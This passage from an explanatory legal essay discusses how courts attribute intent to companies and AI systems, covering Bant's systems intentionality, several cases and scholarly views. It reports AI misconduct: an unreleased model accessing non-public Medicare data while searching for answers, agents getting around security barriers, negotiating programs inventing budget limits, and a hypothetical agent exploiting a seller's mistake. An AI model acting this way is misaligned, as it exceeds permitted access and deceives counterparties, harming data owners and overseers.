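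Her main example is a cook following a recipe. An observer can tell what kind of cake the cook means to bake without reading the cook's mind. As long as the recipe works as written, the result is what the cook intended, even if a machine beats the eggs or a malicious helper folds in the flour, wrongly believing that this will ruin the cake. For the same reason, an employee's private thoughts often have no bearing on what the company meant by a procedure that the employee carried out.

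Suppose the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes. This could be an error, but if the cook left out the steps that only a cake needs, the natural conclusion is that the recipe was for pancakes all along. Bant thinks this conclusion becomes irresistible if pancakes appear every week and the cook changes nothing. The cook can still prove that the pancakes were an error, for instance by showing that a reliable food processor broke down.

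Bant argues that a company always intends its systems in a general sense, because running a system is deliberate conduct. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on the system's features, including what it omits, its default settings and how the company reacts when harm comes to light. She presumes that a company knows the critical features of its systems, since the systems would otherwise work only by luck, and she would require a company that claims a mistake to prove it.

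On this model, the gym's lawyers couldn't rely on the directors' ignorance. A court would consider that members could join online but had to cancel by post, and would look at what the company did after the first few hundred complaints. If it hired more people to persuade callers to stay but nobody to find the letters, the court could conclude that the company meant to keep charging members who had tried to cancel.

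| Rule | Where a court looks | When the gym company knows it is charging people who have left |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | The few people who control the company | A director, or someone of similar rank, knows |
| Collective knowledge | All the employees, added together | Several employees each know part of it |
| Systems intentionality | What the company's systems and practices do over time | The charges are a stable feature of how cancellation works, and it leaves them in place |

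### What did the High Court of Australia say?

*Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a college that offered vocational courses funded through a government loan scheme. The college knew that some people might enrol without realising it or choose courses that didn't suit them, but it removed its safeguards against this. More of these people then stayed enrolled until the date when the college could claim their fees. The regulator argued that this was "unconscionable conduct", which Australian consumer law forbids. The High Court ruled against the college and its acting chief executive, Blake Wills. They had already lost at trial and on a first appeal, as Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* recounts.

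Only two of the seven High Court judges who heard the case clearly adopted reasoning like Bant's. Justice Gordon cited Bant's work and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman reached a similar position separately, under the name "systems liability". Both used the approach to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Descriptions of the decision often credit the whole court with Bant's model. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article for a general audience, Bant (2024) writes that the High Court found that corporations think and act directly through their systems, and the law firm Macpherson Kelley summarises the case in the same way. In her academic article, Bant says only that it is "arguable" that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Gordon's analysis. She points out that neither Gordon nor Edelman limited the reasoning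 to consumer law, but accepts that much will depend on how later judges read it. The decision is important support for systems intentionality, but it didn't settle how Australian courts must determine a company's state of mind.

Gordon and Edelman also differ about which systems count. Edelman wrote of a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Gordon allowed that a system may develop organically as a practice. The difference would decide the gym's case if no senior person had designed the cancellation process and it had got worse over the years. Bant favours Gordon's wider view, because a company could otherwise profit from a long-standing malpractice and then plead that its senior officers hadn't noticed it. Requiring senior approval would also bring back much of the directing-mind rule.

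The court found the college's intention in its systems, but it held Wills, one of the people who ran the college, liable too, for being "knowingly concerned" in what the college did. Bant also applies the model to corporate groups. A parent company may coordinate several subsidiaries in a way that shows what the parent intends. A court could then hold the parent liable for its own conduct, even if it never dealt with the customer, while still treating each subsidiary as a separate legal person.

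### Which rule is closest to interpretivism?

Systems intentionality is by far the closest legal approach to the intentional stance. A court applying it asks which aims and beliefs make sense of patterns in the company's conduct, and doesn't need to find that any individual held them. Bant says that companies *manifest* their states of mind through their systems, meaning that the systems both reveal the state of mind and instantiate it. List's evidential realism requires only that they reveal it, while the claim that they instantiate it is very close to interpretivism proper. Edelman says more cautiously that the law treats the company as having an intention "as though the system, as a construct, were a natural person", which a fictionalist could accept.

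The model differs from interpretivism in two ways. First, it puts the burden of proof on the company, which is a decision about fairness and deterrence that nothing in Dennett's test supports. The second difference is Gordon's claim that systems are "inherently purposive". If a court inferred from this that a company intends whatever its systems reliably do, it would repeat the mistake of saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Suppose a hospital sends appointment reminders only by text message, and old people without mobile phones keep missing their appointments. The hospital intends to send texts, but the results alone don't show that it intends to keep old people away. Someone could test this by telling the hospital about the problem. If it starts posting letters, the missed appointments were a side effect. If it learns that the missed appointments save money and then makes letters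 harder to get, its behaviour is better predicted by assuming that it intends to keep old people away. Bant's distinction between general and specific intention allows for this test, as does her interest in how companies react.

### Contracts that no person read

Courts dealt with programs that make contracts long before language models existed. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act both recognise contracts made by "electronic agents". These are programs that can start or answer a transaction without anyone reviewing it. Two programs can bind their owners even if no person knew about the deal at the time. As Gervais and Nay explain, the intention comes from the decision to use the program for such transactions, so there is no need to ask what the program intended.

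They argue that this rule is no weaker when the program is more independent. Under ordinary agency law, someone who gives a human agent a broad instruction such as "get the best terms you can" bears the risk that the agent will agree to something unexpected. A company is also usually bound by misrepresentations that its agent makes within the agent's authority. So if a company used a negotiating program that invented budget limits, as programs did in Gervais and Nay's experiment, the company would generally have to answer for the invention.

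The owner's decision to use a program doesn't settle every question about a contract, however, because some rules depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply one of these rules to two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no offers. Quoine's software was buying ether, a cryptocurrency, for customers who had to repay ether they had borrowed, and it bought from B2C2. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit for times when the program had too little market data, so B2C2 sold at roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

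A contract can be void if one side makes a fundamental mistake and the other side knows it. The customers would never have agreed to this price, but no one at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority of the court reasoned that the programs were deterministic and did only what people had programmed them to do. The relevant knowledge was therefore the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 and hadn't expected to profit from anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a major error.

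The majority's rule is sensible for a simple program with one author, but it would work badly for an AI agent that notices a seller has left a zero off a price and buys as much as it can before anybody corrects it. The people who trained the agent would know nothing about the seller, so a court would find no guilty knowledge. Someone using the intentional stance would say that the agent knew about the mistake and exploited it. The trial judge in *Quoine* left this kind of case open, saying that the law would develop when computers had, in effect, minds of their own. A court could decide such a case before then by using Lord Mance's test, or by treating the agent as part of the buyer's system and, following Bant, asking what the buyer had set the agent up to do.

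### The chatbot that gave the wrong advice

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was wrong, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt brought a claim, and Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

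The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It didn't need to decide what the chatbot believed, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depended on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since an airline can't normally avoid responsibility for bad advice by blaming the employee who gave it.

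### Does the law need a program's beliefs?

Legal scholars had proposed using the intentional stance on programs long before these cases. In "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), Lawrence Solum imagined an AI system that manages a trust and has to make the decisions a human trustee would make. He expected that if people who dealt with AI systems every day found it practical to treat them as intentional systems, courts would give little weight to the objection that such a system doesn't really understand or intend anything. Nobody would be tempted to treat the systems that way if they behaved no more intelligently than thermostats.

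Giovanni Sartor made a more limited proposal in "Cognitive automata and the law" (2009). He argued that we understand some programs best by taking the intentional stance, and that their cognitive states matter legally when users let them make choices based on the programs' own information, even if the programs have no rights or duties. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed a similar idea through the law of agency in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would say that a program knows a piece of information if it has ready access to it and can use it in doing its job, and they would often attribute that knowledge to the company that uses the program. The company could then no longer claim ignorance of what its software had read just because no employee had read it.

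Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reject this approach in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). They write that when an entity has no intentions of its own, or no single intention, the law can either ascribe one to it or hold people to a standard of reasonable behaviour. For AI, they favour holding the people and companies that design and use the programs to that standard.

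The two approaches often lead to the same result. Suppose a letting agency's program tells a woman that a flat has no damp, although the survey in its files reports damp. Chopra and White could say that the program knew about the damp, and that the agency therefore knew too. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the agency took reasonable care to prevent its program from making false statements. The agency would probably have to pay on either view. But lying is a more serious wrong than carelessness, and in some legal systems it allows the victim to claim more. If the agency had tested its program thoroughly, Ayres and Balkin might not hold it liable at all, whereas Chopra and White could still say that the agency had knowingly misled her.

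Ayres and Balkin can also accept everything Dennett says about prediction. An insurer might predict that the program will hide defects because it "wants" to let flats, and use this to decide what precautions the agency should take. But they think the law shouldn't treat this as the program's guilty knowledge. So they reject one legal use of the intentional stance, though taking the stance may well be the easiest way to foresee the risks they want people to guard against.

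### Five factors and a human defendant

Gervais and Nay try to keep the useful part of both approaches. They separate a *status* question, whether an AI system is a legal person, from an *attribution* question, whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional for some particular purpose. They treat compensation, regulation and insurance as a further matter, which they call governance. On status, they answer no. For attribution, they propose five factors:

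- *Autonomy and initiative.* The system chooses its own means or starts actions without human control at the time.
- *Goal persistence.* It keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
- *Inducement of reliance.* Its designers made it in a way that predictably leads people to trust it.
- *Opacity.* Nobody, including its designers, can reconstruct why it did what it did.
- *Deployment context.* It works in a field such as finance or health care, or with children or other vulnerable people.

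An interpretivist would recognise autonomy and goal persistence as evidence of intention, but the other three factors are reasons for holding somebody liable. A system isn't more purposeful because no one understands it or because it is used in a children's hospital rather than a toy shop. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the factors don't establish intent "metaphysically", and that a system may meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law. Still, it might be clearer to say that courts should sometimes hold companies liable without proof of intent, as they do for dangerous products, than to call the conduct intentional because the victims were vulnerable.

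People remain liable whatever a court finds about the system. Gervais and Nay divide responsibility among those who develop the system, deploy it, build it into a workflow and use it. Some scholars, such as Gabriel Hallevy, have proposed making AI systems criminally liable. Gervais and Nay reply that a court can't punish, deter or shame a program, and that any money would have to come from its developer or deployer. They also answer the objection that attributing intent to a system amounts to making it a legal person. A company acquires many rights and duties when it becomes a legal person, but finding a chatbot's conduct intentional for one legal purpose gives the chatbot no right to own property or to sue, and no duty to pay.

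Their treatment of recklessness shows how courts could use a prediction about a program against a person. Under the Model Penal Code, someone is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If a company's own tests show that its agent will find a way around almost any obstacle, the company can hardly say it had no idea the agent might get around a security barrier. Here the stance helps establish what the company could foresee, and nobody has to decide whether the agent is to blame. The law has long handled animals in a similar way. A dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone if he knew it was inclined to bite.

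*Garcia v. Character Technologies* follows the same pattern. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. The company described the chatbot as a neutral tool and its words as protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that basis. According to Gervais and Nay, the court concentrated on whether the company should have foreseen that users would become emotionally dependent, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The ruling allowed the case to continue without establishing that the company had done wrong.

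Legislators have begun to bar the excuse that Air Canada seemed to be making. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* describes California's AB 316, a law that stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence in a civil case that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

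### Who answered in Sydney?

In June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney asked OpenAI to account for this. The company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, came instead. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

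The apology was for what the company had done. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, in an email to a public address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon, asked about the delay, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learnt to inform people sooner. The model's aims came up only as part of the explanation, when OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers. This is a predictive attribution, and nobody seems to have expected the model to justify itself.

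Kwon called the breach accidental, meaning that OpenAI hadn't intended it. From the intentional stance, it doesn't look like an accident on the model's part, since getting into the portal helped it find what it was looking for. On Bant's model, a court would ask whether OpenAI's system had malfunctioned, like a broken food processor, or had done what it was set up to do, like a pancake recipe. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, which makes a one-off malfunction less plausible. But the company may not have known about the pattern until it reviewed its records, so a court would learn more about its intentions from what it changed afterwards. Kwon told the committee about new monitoring and a policy of immediate notification.

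The question of intent is harder to avoid in criminal law. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) argued that an AI agent can't hold intent, so the fault must lie with the person or company that deployed it. But if the offence requires intent and the company had none either, there may be no offender at all. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the Australian government said it would make AI companies report such incidents and would consider changing the criminal law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* adds that one option is an offence of failing to prevent harm. Depending on how Parliament drafts the offence, prosecutors might have to prove only that a company's agent did something it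 shouldn't have and that the company hadn't taken proper steps to stop it.
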